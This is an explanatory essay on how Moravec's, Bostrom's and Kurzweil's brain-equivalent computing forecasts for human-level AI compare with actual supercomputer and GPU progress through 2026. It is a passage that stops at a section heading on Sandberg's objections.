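# Why mid-2000s brain-equivalent compute forecasts missed, and what the misses teach

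## What did the brain-equivalent computing forecasts predict?

Brain-equivalent computing forecasts are attempts to date the arrival of human-level artificial intelligence by comparing computers with the human brain. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to do what a brain does, projects when computers will reach that speed, and infers when machines could match human intellect. The best-known examples come from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon; Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford; and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author. By the mid-2000s, their estimates for the brain ranged from 10^14 (a hundred trillion) to 10^17 operations per second. Human-level AI here means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, though the three writers did not all use that definition.

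Supercomputers passed the lowest of these figures in 2005. On 30 October that year, Bostrom added a postscript to *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) reporting that IBM's Blue Gene/L, then the fastest computer in the world, had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, more than Moravec's figure for the brain. It also said that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred in recent years. Together, these remarks would refute the forecasting method only if the forecasters had expected AI to appear as soon as the fastest supercomputer matched a brain, and for the most part they did not.

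### Speed, amount and Moore's law

The forecasters measured a computer's speed in operations per second, where an operation is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers. Bostrom writes this unit as ops, and Kurzweil writes cps, for calculations per second. Moravec usually counts in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, so 100 million MIPS is 10^14 ops. AI researchers today mostly use FLOP/s, or floating-point operations (arithmetic on decimal numbers) per second. These units do not convert exactly, but the forecasters worked to the nearest factor of ten.

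The old brain figures are speeds. A figure of 10^14 operations per second (ops) is the rate at which a computer would have to work to keep pace with a brain, and it leaves out the computation needed to produce the program that does so. An AI system today needs both training compute, the total number of operations that go into producing the model, and running compute, the speed needed to use the model afterwards. A slower machine can reach the same total by running longer: a computer running at 10^14 ops completes about 9 × 10^18 operations in a day, and one ten times slower completes as many in ten days.

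The forecasters relied on Moore's law to project hardware progress. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. Bostrom remarked that the law's meaning was no longer clear, since people quoted different doubling times and applied a rule about components to the speed of whole computers. He preferred to restate it as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, or price-performance. Moravec and Kurzweil plotted much the same quantity, the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, back to the mechanical calculators of around 1900.

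If speed doubles every T years, the wait for a given target is T × log2(target ÷ present speed). Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 ops. Moravec's brain estimate of 10^14 ops is 67 times as much, or about six doublings, which take six years if speed doubles every twelve months and nine years if it doubles every eighteen. Bostrom's published range, 2004 to 2008, is slightly wider. None of these writers worried much about the exact brain figure, because the wait grows only with the logarithm of the target. If an estimate is too low by a factor of a thousand, reaching the true figure takes only ten more doublings, or ten to fifteen years.

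A complete forecast needs an estimate of the brain's computing speed, a projection of hardware progress, and an assumption about how long after the hardware AI will arrive. It also needs to specify which kind of computer must match the brain. The fastest supercomputer costs tens of millions of dollars and a personal computer about a thousand, and in these forecasts the personal computer reaches the brain's speed ten to twenty years after the supercomputer. Much of the later disagreement about who predicted what comes from confusing these two dates.

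### Moravec, 1974 to 2004

As a graduate student in the early 1970s, Moravec was trying to make a computer see in three dimensions. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), a short account of how his expectations had changed, he recalled that the laboratory's PDP-10 was hopelessly slow even for simple stereoscopic vision. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed with him, holding that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec compared switching events in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that matching the brain would take about 10^12 ops, when AI researchers had machines of about 10^6. Colleagues thought this estimate horribly pessimistic when he first wrote it up in 1974.

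He thought the gap could close quickly. The price of a transistor had been falling a hundredfold every decade, and Intel was starting to sell a computer on a chip. He reasoned that a million of these chips wired together would provide 10^12 ops. An effort on the scale of the Apollo programme might achieve this in ten years for a few billion dollars.

The earliest date for AI itself that any of the three put in writing comes from Moravec (1976), *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay he revised in 1978. He estimated that existing machines were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks those systems are specially wired for, such as seeing. He argued that engineers could close even the millionfold gap in ten years, and sketched a system that would use the new hardware and offer a means of achieving human equivalence "perhaps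 by the next decade". The forecast failed, as the 1980s ended without human-level AI. Moravec had qualified it with "perhaps", and by his later account he was assuming an Apollo-sized budget that never came.

Moravec recalled that by the end of the 1970s he had given up on an Apollo-style AI project, but thought an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce the necessary supercomputer in about twenty years. By the mid-1980s that seemed unlikely too, so he began asking when the machine would become cheap enough to build without a major effort, rather than how soon a government could build it if it tried.

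In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^13 operations per second. He scaled up from the retina, whose function he could compare with known steps in computer vision. An estimate based on the computation a program needs to do the job of one brain part is called a functional estimate. He wrote that if the historical trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. In 2004 he recalled the forecast slightly differently, as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030.

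Ten years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) raised the figure again, to 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 ops, mainly because he now scaled from retina to brain by volume instead of by number of neurons. The target rose tenfold, but the date for cheap hardware hardly moved because new price data from the 1990s showed computing getting cheaper faster than he had assumed, with performance doubling every twelve months. He expected machines "suitable for humanlike robots" in the 2020s and 10^14 ops in home computers before 2030.

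Moravec also wrote in the 1998 article that the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of 100 of the brain's computing power, and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough to match it. But he did not expect them to produce AI. He argued that nobody would use a rare $20 million machine to develop one humanlike intelligence when millions of people were available, and that physicists needed such machines for calculations nothing else could do. He thought machines with humanlike performance would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

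Moravec's forecast rested on the view that AI had been held back by the computers researchers had, and that the speed of the world's fastest computer mattered very little. He estimated that between 1960 and 1990 general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold while the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, because researchers moved from large shared machines to ever cheaper ones as budgets shrank and the number of researchers grew. After 1990 their computers began to double in speed every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs that read text and recognised speech followed.

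The article gives only a loose date for AI itself. Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape and computing to a rising flood, which had covered arithmetic long ago and was now reaching chess and theorem proving. At the present rate, he wrote, the water would cover the high ground, which he labelled locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, "within another half century", which means by about 2048.

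### Did Moravec predict AI for 2010?

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a widely read essay arguing that comparisons with biology have never been a sound way to predict when AI will arrive, attributes a much earlier date to Moravec. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote it as a series of imaginary conversations. In the first, set in 1988, a character called Hans Moravec presents *Mind Children* and predicts strong AI in "2010 or thereabouts". If Moravec did predict that, the most careful of the early forecasts failed outright; otherwise, its date for AI is still ahead.

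Several readers objected in the comments below the essay. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called the attribution uncharitable and traced it to the sentence about the $10 million supercomputer, which concerns only hardware. He read the surrounding text to mean that Moravec expected large effects from AI somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, went back to the book and found the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028, though he took the passage to be about computing power in a personal computer. Two pages later he found what looked like a claim that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038. He found nothing earlier or more precise. The essayist Gwern similarly argued that, in the 1998 article, Moravec treated cheap computing as a precondition for the research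 to really start and did not commit to how long that research would take.

Yudkowsky replied to Gwern that Moravec might have revised his argument between 1988 and 1998, after seeing his earlier prediction become less likely. The page headings that Kokotajlo quoted are evidence against this, because they come from the 1988 book. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) is also evidence against it. In it, Moravec expected a thousandfold increase in computer power over the coming decade to make possible robots with the sensory and motor competence of a reptile, and he expected later developments to come from growing computer power over the next half-century. That timeline is not a forecast of human-level AI for 2010.

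One piece of evidence on the other side concerns the link between hardware and AI. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or the best one any researcher could get. If it was the typical researcher's, he pointed out, one could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the best one, Moravec still had to show how fast that machine had been between 1960 and 1990. Moravec answered with a small model in which an ordinary workstation, costing $100,000 a year with support, runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, and the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach full AI in year 20, when their machines reach the 10^8 MIPS needed for full human performance. If half of them are fired and the others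 get twice the computing, the date becomes year 19, provided that 500 people can make the same discoveries in less time. With only ten researchers, each using a $10 million supercomputer, the hardware is good enough in year 14.

In this model AI arrives in the year that the researchers' machines are fast enough, with no further wait for software, which is close to the assumption Yudkowsky attacks. Taken literally, the model gives an embarrassing date of 2017, which is year 20 if 1998 is year 1. But Moravec offered it as a simplified illustration, and a workstation at $100,000 a year is far from the $1,000 machine in his article, so the model's structure deserves more weight than its dates. In the supercomputer case, he did not think ten researchers could get through enough trial and error in fourteen years, since many contributions depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery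 tickets". He therefore did not equate having adequate hardware in a few expensive machines with having AI.

Moravec's texts show that he forecast a supercomputer for 2010, not AI. His 1988 book points to AI between 2028 and 2038, and his 1998 article to any time up to the middle of the century. Gwern's *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list of questions for a planned interview, puts Moravec's forecast of human-level AI at roughly 2040, which fits both. Yudkowsky's argument against the method does not depend on the 2010 date, and Moravec did make an AI forecast in the 1970s that has already failed.

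Others in the 1998 discussion were more optimistic than Moravec about hardware. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, noted on Hanson's commentary page that IBM's Deep Blue had played chess at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, and guessed that cheap reprogrammable chips could give a machine the same power outside chess. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI was already available and the rest was "merely" programming, for which he gave no date. By Moravec's figure, that machine would still have been about thirty times too slow.

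### Bostrom, 1997 to 2008

In his paper, Bostrom used Moravec's 10^14 ops as the low estimate and added a high one. The high one was a synapse-count estimate: he multiplied the brain's 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections (synapses) each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the product to 10^17 ops. He predicted that the fastest supercomputers would reach the low figure between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024, depending on whether speed doubled every twelve months or every eighteen.

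The second range is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same paper. Bostrom thought Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years or so, or after about 2012. Growth might well continue, but one could no longer use the law to argue that it would. All of the dates for 10^17 ops fall after that point. He still concluded that the hardware for human-equivalent AI would likely exist within the first quarter of the century.

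He added that people working on general AI might not have computers as fast as the record-holding machine for up to another decade, depending on funding. He expected the software to come mainly from neuroscience. Researchers would find out which learning rules the brain uses and how a newborn's brain is wired, then build a network on those principles and let it learn from cameras, microphones and robot limbs. He estimated that they would have the necessary knowledge in fifteen years, by 2012, but called this "a wild guess". The estimate covered only the basic principles, not a full understanding of the brain.

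Bostrom never combined these numbers into a date for human-level AI. Doing so with the low brain figure and the guess about neuroscience gives an earliest possible date of about 2012, or somewhere between 2014 and 2018 if the laboratories had to wait the full ten years for their machines. In the abstract, he makes a case for believing that superhuman AI, a higher standard than human-level AI, would exist within the first third of the century. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills, and expected it to follow human-level AI fairly soon.

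Bostrom reviewed his forecast in a series of postscripts. In October 1998 he noted an order for a supercomputer of 10^13 ops and judged it in line with Moore's law or slightly ahead. In August 2000 he thought hardware was advancing somewhat faster than expected, because IBM was planning a machine of more than 10^15 ops for about 2005. He added that software progress was harder to quantify. In the 2005 postscript, he reported the news about Blue Gene/L and also raised the top of his range. Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM, aimed to simulate a small column of brain tissue in great detail, and Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would need about 2 × 10^19 ops, a hundred times his previous high estimate.

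The abstract should be read alongside the last postscript, from March 2008. In it, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and had not meant to deny that one could make a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. He had attached no probability to the original claim, so it is hard to tell whether this was a retreat or a clarification. The date is still some years off, and a miss would not contradict a forecast of less than 50%.

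### Kurzweil, 2001 to 2005

Kurzweil gave the most dates and the most exact ones. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second for the brain. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010, $1,000 of computing to reach it around 2023, and one cent of computing to reach it around 2037.

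His projection differs from a plain Moore's law in that the rate of growth itself grows. Computer speed per dollar, he found, had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. He fitted a curve to 49 machines from the twentieth century:

log10(cps per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11

The formula gives about 10^16 for 2023 and passes the brain figure within the following year. The same essay also predicts that personal computers will match a brain by around 2020, when the formula gives only about a twentieth of the required speed, so Kurzweil's dates are less exact than they look. He also assumed that from 2000 onwards the calculations would be of a kind suited to imitating neurons, at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones. He estimated that without this assumption the dates would be about six years later.

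In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), Kurzweil put the computing needed to match the human brain at 10^16 calculations per second, slightly below his earlier estimate, and expected that speed to cost $1,000 by around 2020. His main projection that year put the date at 2025, but he brought it forward to 2020 by counting on specialised chips and the idle capacity of computers connected to the internet.

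In 2001, Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain with ever better scanners. In the Forbes piece, he expected effective models of most of the brain in two decades, by about 2025. Elsewhere in 2005, he expected the $1,000 hardware around 2020 and the software about ten years later.

*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs the argument of Kurzweil's 2005 book and sets out the resulting dates. Kurzweil predicted, and placed a bet, that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. He expected the singularity, his name for a change so fast and deep that it breaks the continuity of human history, around 2045. He got that date by comparing the computing capacity that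 industry would produce each year with the capacity of all living human brains together, which he put at 10^26 cps. Annual production would roughly equal that figure in the early 2030s and exceed it a billion times over in the mid-2040s. AI Impacts found it unclear why the turning point should come at a factor of a billion rather than at equality.

### The dates side by side

In the table, "past" means only that the calendar had gone beyond the date by December 2026, whether or not the predicted thing happened.

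| Forecast | Brain figure | Supercomputer hardware | $1,000 hardware | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | up to a million times a PDP-10 | about ten years (past) | no date | perhaps the 1980s (past) |
| Moravec, *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10^13 ops | before 2010 (past) | by 2030 (not yet due) | about 2028 to 2038 (not yet due) |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 ops | by about 2008 (past) | in the 2020s (not yet due) | by about 2048 (not yet due) |
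| Bostrom, low figure | 10^14 ops | 2004 to 2008 (past) | no date | superintelligence by 2033, at under 50% (not yet due) |
| Bostrom, high figure | 10^17 ops | 2015 to 2024 (past) | no date | as above |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 ops | by 2010 (past) | about 2020 to 2023 (past) | no date |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 ops | about 2010 (past) | about 2020 to 2025 (past) | Turing test by 2029 (not yet due) |

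Every forecast from 1988 onwards that gives dates for both the first sufficiently fast supercomputer and human-level AI puts them many years apart. The gap is about 19 years for Kurzweil, 18 to 28 for Moravec in 1988, and as much as 40 for Moravec in 1998. Having a brain-equivalent supercomputer but no human-level AI in 2005 was therefore roughly what these writers had predicted. The claims checkable in 2026 are mostly about hardware, along with Bostrom's guess that neuroscience would be ready by 2012.

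## Did the computing power arrive on schedule?

The supercomputers arrived on time. The world's fastest machine passed both ends of Bostrom's range for the brain, 10^14 and 10^17 ops, within the years he gave. The forecasts for cheap computers have a mixed record. A home computer could reach Moravec's figure in 2025, within the decade he had named. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 ops by 2025 at the latest, but it still buys only between a two-hundredth and a fifth of that, depending on what counts as an operation.

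### The supercomputer record

The TOP500 project has ranked the world's 500 fastest computers every June and November since 1993. It times each machine on Linpack, a program that solves a large set of linear equations, and counts operations in double precision (64-bit numbers). These measured speeds are lower than the hardware's theoretical peak. On the June 2005 list, IBM's Blue Gene/L scored 1.37 × 10^14 operations per second against a peak of 1.84 × 10^14.

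| Threshold | First machine past it | List | Forecast for that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Blue Gene/L, 1.37 × 10^14 | June 2005 | Bostrom: 2004 to 2008; Moravec: by about 2008 |
| 10^15 | Roadrunner, 1.03 × 10^15 | June 2008 | Bostrom's postscript of 2000: about 2005 |
| 10^16 | K computer, 1.05 × 10^16 | November 2011 | Kurzweil in 2005: early in the 2010s |
| 10^17 | Summit, 1.22 × 10^17 | June 2018 | Bostrom: 2015 to 2024 |

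TOP500's *November 2005* list shows Blue Gene/L at 2.8 × 10^14, after IBM had doubled its size, and no other machine above 10^14. Roadrunner, which IBM built for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, first sustained a speed above 10^15 on 26 May 2008, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier*. It took first place on TOP500's *June 2008* list. Machines reached 10^15 three years later than Bostrom's postscript of 2000 had suggested, so his original ranges were more accurate than the update.

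Kurzweil's 2001 forecast for supercomputers was too early, but his 2005 forecast was right. In 2001 he expected them to reach 2 × 10^16 ops, his estimate for the brain, by 2010. Japan's K computer, the fastest machine on TOP500's November 2011 list, had only about half of that. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he lowered the brain figure to 10^16 and expected supercomputers to reach it "early in the next decade". The K computer did so in 2011.

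Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed Bostrom's high figure on TOP500's *June 2018* list. China's Sunway TaihuLight had come close, holding first place for two years at 9.3 × 10^16 (ServerWatch, *Top500 Supercomputer List Crowns New U.S. Champ*, 2018). Moravec's 1988 forecast of a $10 million machine with 10^13 ops before 2010 is harder to score because the lists don't include prices. But every machine in the top ten was above 10^13 by June 2005, so he was probably right too.

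Measured from Bostrom's starting point in December 1997, supercomputers reached both of his thresholds at a pace of about one doubling every 15 months, midway between the 12 and 18 months he had assumed. But growth slowed sharply after 2011. Between June 2005 and November 2011, the record rose 77-fold, doubling about once a year. It then took until June 2026 to rise another 209-fold, doubling every 1.9 years. If the earlier pace had continued, supercomputers would have reached 10^17 in early 2015, the first year of Bostrom's range. At the later pace, starting from 1997, they would have reached it in about 2028, after the range had ended. They reached it within the range because the earlier growth was fast enough to offset the slowdown.

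The slowdown affected the whole list, not just the machine at the top. TOP500's *Highlights* (2018) put the combined speed of all 500 machines at 1.22 × 10^18 in June 2018, up from 7.5 × 10^17 a year before, and described this growth as well below the trend that held until 2013. Owners were also replacing their machines less often. New machines pushed 201 others off the list in the six months to June 2005, but only about 128 in the six months to June 2018. The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). Bostrom had written that Moore's law would lose its predictive power after about 2012, which was close to when the old supercomputer trend ended.

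Supercomputers now far exceed the old brain figures, at least on Linpack. China's LineShine leads the November 2026 list with 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second, 22 times Bostrom's high figure. LineShine's speed is still about a ninth of the 2 × 10^19 operations per second he calculated in 2005 for simulating a whole brain in the detail of the Blue Brain project. TOP500 also reports a second benchmark, HPCG, which spends much more of its time moving data. LineShine leads there too, but with only 2.2 × 10^16. That is more than Kurzweil's figure for the brain and less than Bostrom's high figure.

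### What $1,000 buys

Moravec and Kurzweil cared more about the price of a brain-equivalent computer than about the speed record. The cheapest fast arithmetic a consumer can buy is in a graphics card. These cards are designed to draw the images in video games, but AI researchers also use them. A good test case is NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5090, which went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX "Blackwell" GPUs*.

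By NVIDIA's specifications, the card has 21,760 small arithmetic units running at up to 2.407 billion cycles per second. Each can do two operations per cycle on 32-bit numbers, so the peak speed is 21,760 × 2.407 × 10^9 × 2, or 1.05 × 10^14 operations per second. One card's peak speed almost exactly matches Moravec's figure for the brain, at twice his price.

US consumer prices have roughly doubled since Moravec published his article in 1998, so $2,000 in 2025 is about what he meant by $1,000. Adjusted for inflation, his hardware forecast for the 2020s came true in January 2025. The comparison slightly favors the card, because its speed is a theoretical peak and its price excludes the rest of the computer. His 1988 target of 10^13 ops for $1,000 by 2030 was easier, and commercial hardware exceeded it years ago.

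The next table gives operations per second per $1,000, not adjusted for inflation. It uses launch prices and adds two cards, the RTX 4090 (2022, $1,599) and the RTX 5080 (2025, $999).

| Numbers used | RTX 4090 (2022) | RTX 5090 (2025) | RTX 5080 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^13 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 5.6 × 10^13 |
| 16-bit | 2.1 × 10^14 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 2.3 × 10^14 |
| 8-bit | 4.1 × 10^14 | 4.2 × 10^14 | 4.5 × 10^14 |
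| 4-bit | not available | 8.4 × 10^14 | 9.0 × 10^14 |
| 4-bit, skipping zeros | not available | 1.7 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^15 |

The rows differ in precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. A 32-bit number is accurate to about seven decimal digits, while a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. The last row also relies on a feature that skips multiplications by zero, which helps only if the program has enough zeros in the right places. TOP500 ranks supercomputers by their speed in double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic, which gaming cards like these do at about a sixty-fourth of their 32-bit speed. At that precision, $1,000 buys a little under 10^12 operations per second, so neither Moravec's computer nor Kurzweil's has arrived by the TOP500 standard.

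The old forecasts don't specify which row to use. Moravec counted instructions, while NVIDIA counts FLOP/s. Grace (2015), for AI Impacts, converted between the two with a formula that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to real computers: millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89. This converts Moravec's 100 million MIPS to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which all three cards exceed in 32-bit arithmetic even without adjusting for inflation. Counting lower-precision arithmetic may also be reasonable, since Bostrom's high estimate assumed that each signal in the brain carries only about 5 bits. For Moravec's figure, the choice of row changes the arrival date by a few years at most.

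No row reaches Kurzweil's 10^16. The two newer cards fall short by a factor of about 180 to 190 in 32-bit arithmetic, 11 or 12 in plain 4-bit arithmetic, and 5.5 to 6 with the zero-skipping feature. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 would narrow the gap by less than a factor of two. Kurzweil had counted on specialised chips to raise price-performance a thousandfold for repetitive calculations, and on the idle capacity of other people's computers for another factor of 100 to 1,000. The 4-bit circuits in the RTX 5090 are a fair example of the specialised hardware he had in mind, and they run 16 times as fast as its 32-bit circuits, or 32 times as fast when they skip zeros.

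Moravec later lost confidence in his 1998 forecast. Grace quotes a 2009 article in which he wrote that costs had fallen more slowly since 1990, that home computers ran at about 10,000 MIPS, and that closing the gap with the brain would take another 20 or 30 years. That moved his date to between 2029 and 2039, but the 1998 forecast turned out to be more accurate. The revision probably went wrong because it tracked CPUs, while graphics cards were becoming the cheapest source of arithmetic.

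Grace also questioned the $1,000 threshold. A $1,000 computer that runs 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, far less than the wage of any human it could replace. A machine that could do the work of someone paid $50 an hour would be worth building at around $1 million, and hardware reaches that price more than a decade before it reaches $1,000. Grace estimated that, at 2015 prices, renting enough computing to match the brain cost about $3 an hour using Moravec's estimate of the brain and about $1,000 an hour using Kurzweil's. Grace remarked that if Moravec's figure were right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution would already have begun.

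### Why the growth slowed

Until the early 2000s, much of the gain in computer speed came from running each processor at a higher clock rate, the number of cycles it completes per second. A higher rate needs a higher voltage, and power consumption rises with the square of the voltage, so the chips got hotter. In 2005, Kurzweil reported that Intel had until recently concentrated on making single processors faster but was starting to put several on one chip, which gives more computing for the same heat.

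Clock rates have hardly changed since 2005. The June 2005 list gives clock rates for four of the ten fastest supercomputers, ranging from 1.4 to 2.2 billion cycles per second. Twenty years later, the RTX 5090 runs at up to 2.4 billion, slightly slower than the RTX 4090 before it.

Parallel hardware made up for much of the loss. Blue Gene/L had 65,536 processor cores in June 2005, and LineShine has 13.8 million, 210 times as many. Each LineShine core is also about 76 times as fast, mostly because it does far more operations per cycle. Bostrom expected something like this in his 2000 postscript. He noted that Blue Gene would get its power from massive parallelism rather than much faster processors, and that computing power per dollar might therefore diverge from the speed of a single chip.

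Lower precision supplied the rest of the gain, at least for programs that can tolerate it. On the RTX 5090, each halving of precision, from 16 bits to 8 and from 8 to 4, doubles the speed. Comparing speeds at different precisions has made recent progress look faster than it is. NVIDIA's headline speed for AI work rose from 1,321 trillion operations per second on the RTX 4090, using 8-bit arithmetic, to 3,352 trillion on the RTX 5090, using 4-bit arithmetic. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* put the gain at 27% in a like-for-like comparison. Precision also can't fall much further, since 4 bits can be halved only twice.

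The newer card is 27% faster but cost 25% more at launch, so 32-bit speed per dollar rose by only about 1%, as the table shows. NVIDIA made both cards with the same 4-nanometre process, and the newer one has a 23% larger chip and uses 28% more power. In 2015 Grace estimated that the price of computing was falling tenfold every four years, which would have meant almost a fourfold improvement over the same period. Two top-end cards from one company are weak evidence for a trend, and the RTX 5080 does slightly better, with 9% more speed per dollar than the RTX 4090. Still, none of these cards comes close to the yearly doubling that Moravec and Kurzweil projected.

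### Kurzweil's accelerating curve and the eight-year claim

Kurzweil expected the opposite of a slowdown. *The Singularity Is Near* has an appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), that derives his accelerating growth from a simple model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to power, because better computers help engineers design the next ones:

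V = c1 × W

dW/dt = c2 × V

Together these equations give ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time. Kurzweil then added the resources that the world devotes to computing, N, and assumed that they grow exponentially too, as N = c3 × e^(c4 × t). The growth of knowledge becomes dW/dt = c2 × N × V, and the solution is

W = W0 × exp((c1 × c2 × c3 ÷ c4) × e^(c4 × t))

This is a double exponential, the same form as the curve he had fitted to past machines in 2001.

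The model assumes that spending never stops growing exponentially and that new knowledge never gets harder to find. Bostrom had been more cautious about spending, noting in the late 1990s that a modern chip factory could cost over $2 billion and that progress might slow when funding levelled off, "as it sooner or later will". The assumption about knowledge looks no safer, given how little the RTX 5090 improved on its predecessor.

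Kurzweil's curve gives about 5 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2025. That is roughly 1,000 times what the RTX 5090 provides for the same money in 32-bit arithmetic, and 60 times what it provides in 4-bit. The curve reached the card's 32-bit figure in late 2015, so by this measure real hardware was about nine years behind.

One of Kurzweil's main defences of his dates relies on the same curve. If he had underestimated the brain's computing needs by a factor of a thousand, he wrote, the singularity would come only about eight years later. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so this implies one every 0.8 years. His formula gives a similar delay of eight and a half years, with $1,000 buying 10^16 calculations per second just before 2023 and 10^19 in the middle of 2031. He added that larger errors would add relatively little further delay, because the doubling time keeps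 shrinking.

| Brain underestimated by a factor of | Doublings needed | Delay according to Kurzweil | Delay at one doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| a thousand | 10 | about 8 years | 20 years |
| a million | 20 | about 15 years | 40 years |
| a billion | 30 | about 21 years | 60 years |

The last column is close to the pace of supercomputers since 2011. Supercomputers took 13 years, from 2005 to 2018, to get from 10^14 to 10^17, even with six fast years at the start. Kurzweil's book is inconsistent about the rate. In the chapter with the eight-year claim, he also predicts that $1,000 will buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2025 and about 10^17 in the early 2030s, not counting gains from specialised chips or borrowed computers. That is a doubling about every two years.

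The wait still grows only with the logarithm of the brain's estimated computing power, but an error in that estimate shifts the arrival date by more than twice as many years as Kurzweil thought. He estimated 10^16 for reproducing what the brain's regions do and 10^19 for simulating the details of every neuron. That difference amounts to eight years at the growth rate he expected, but to 20 years at one doubling every two years, which moves the hardware's arrival from 2025 to 2045, the year he set for the singularity.

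## Were the estimates of the brain's computing power wrong?

Underestimating the brain's computing power probably explains only a small part of why the forecasts missed. Supercomputers passed 10^14 operations per second in 2005, and human-level AI did not follow. This may be because the brain does far more than 10^14 operations per second, and the forecasters' own estimates ran from 10^14 to about 10^19. Later research hasn't settled the question, but it gives the higher estimates only modest support. Current AI models also seem to need about as much arithmetic per second as Moravec estimated for a brain, or less.

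### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The retina is a paper-thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It turns an image into signals, which travel to the brain along the million fibres of the optic nerve. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, chose it as his yardstick because scientists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs did a similar job. Each fibre carries a signal about differences in brightness in one patch of the image, which amounts to detecting an edge or a movement. The retina processes about ten images per second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection:

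1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 ops for the retina

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina:

10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 ops for the brain

Kurzweil repeated the calculation by weight. He counted only the fifth of the retina's thickness that processes images, which he estimated weighs 0.02 grams. By his figures, the brain is 75,000 times heavier, which gives nearly the same answer.

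The result depends heavily on how one scales up from the retina to the brain. In the 1980s, Moravec scaled by neuron count and got 10^13. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. His 1998 text uses round numbers of 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, and scaling by those would give only 10^12. The same figure for the retina can therefore yield anything from 10^12 to 10^14 for the brain, and Moravec chose the top of that range.

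Moravec's estimate allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He thought this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind efficient programs that do the job of about a thousand neurons together without copying any of them. Bostrom pointed out that if engineers can learn to write such programs only by studying a complete artificial brain, the programs will come too late to help them build the first one.

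Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, used chess as a rough check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. He noted that chess machines reached world-champion level when their specialised processing power was about a thirtieth of that estimate. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he took this as support for the retina calculation. But nobody had measured how efficiently a brain plays chess. An efficiency of 1 in 3,000 would have sounded just as plausible and would have implied a brain figure a hundred times higher.

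### Sandberg's objections

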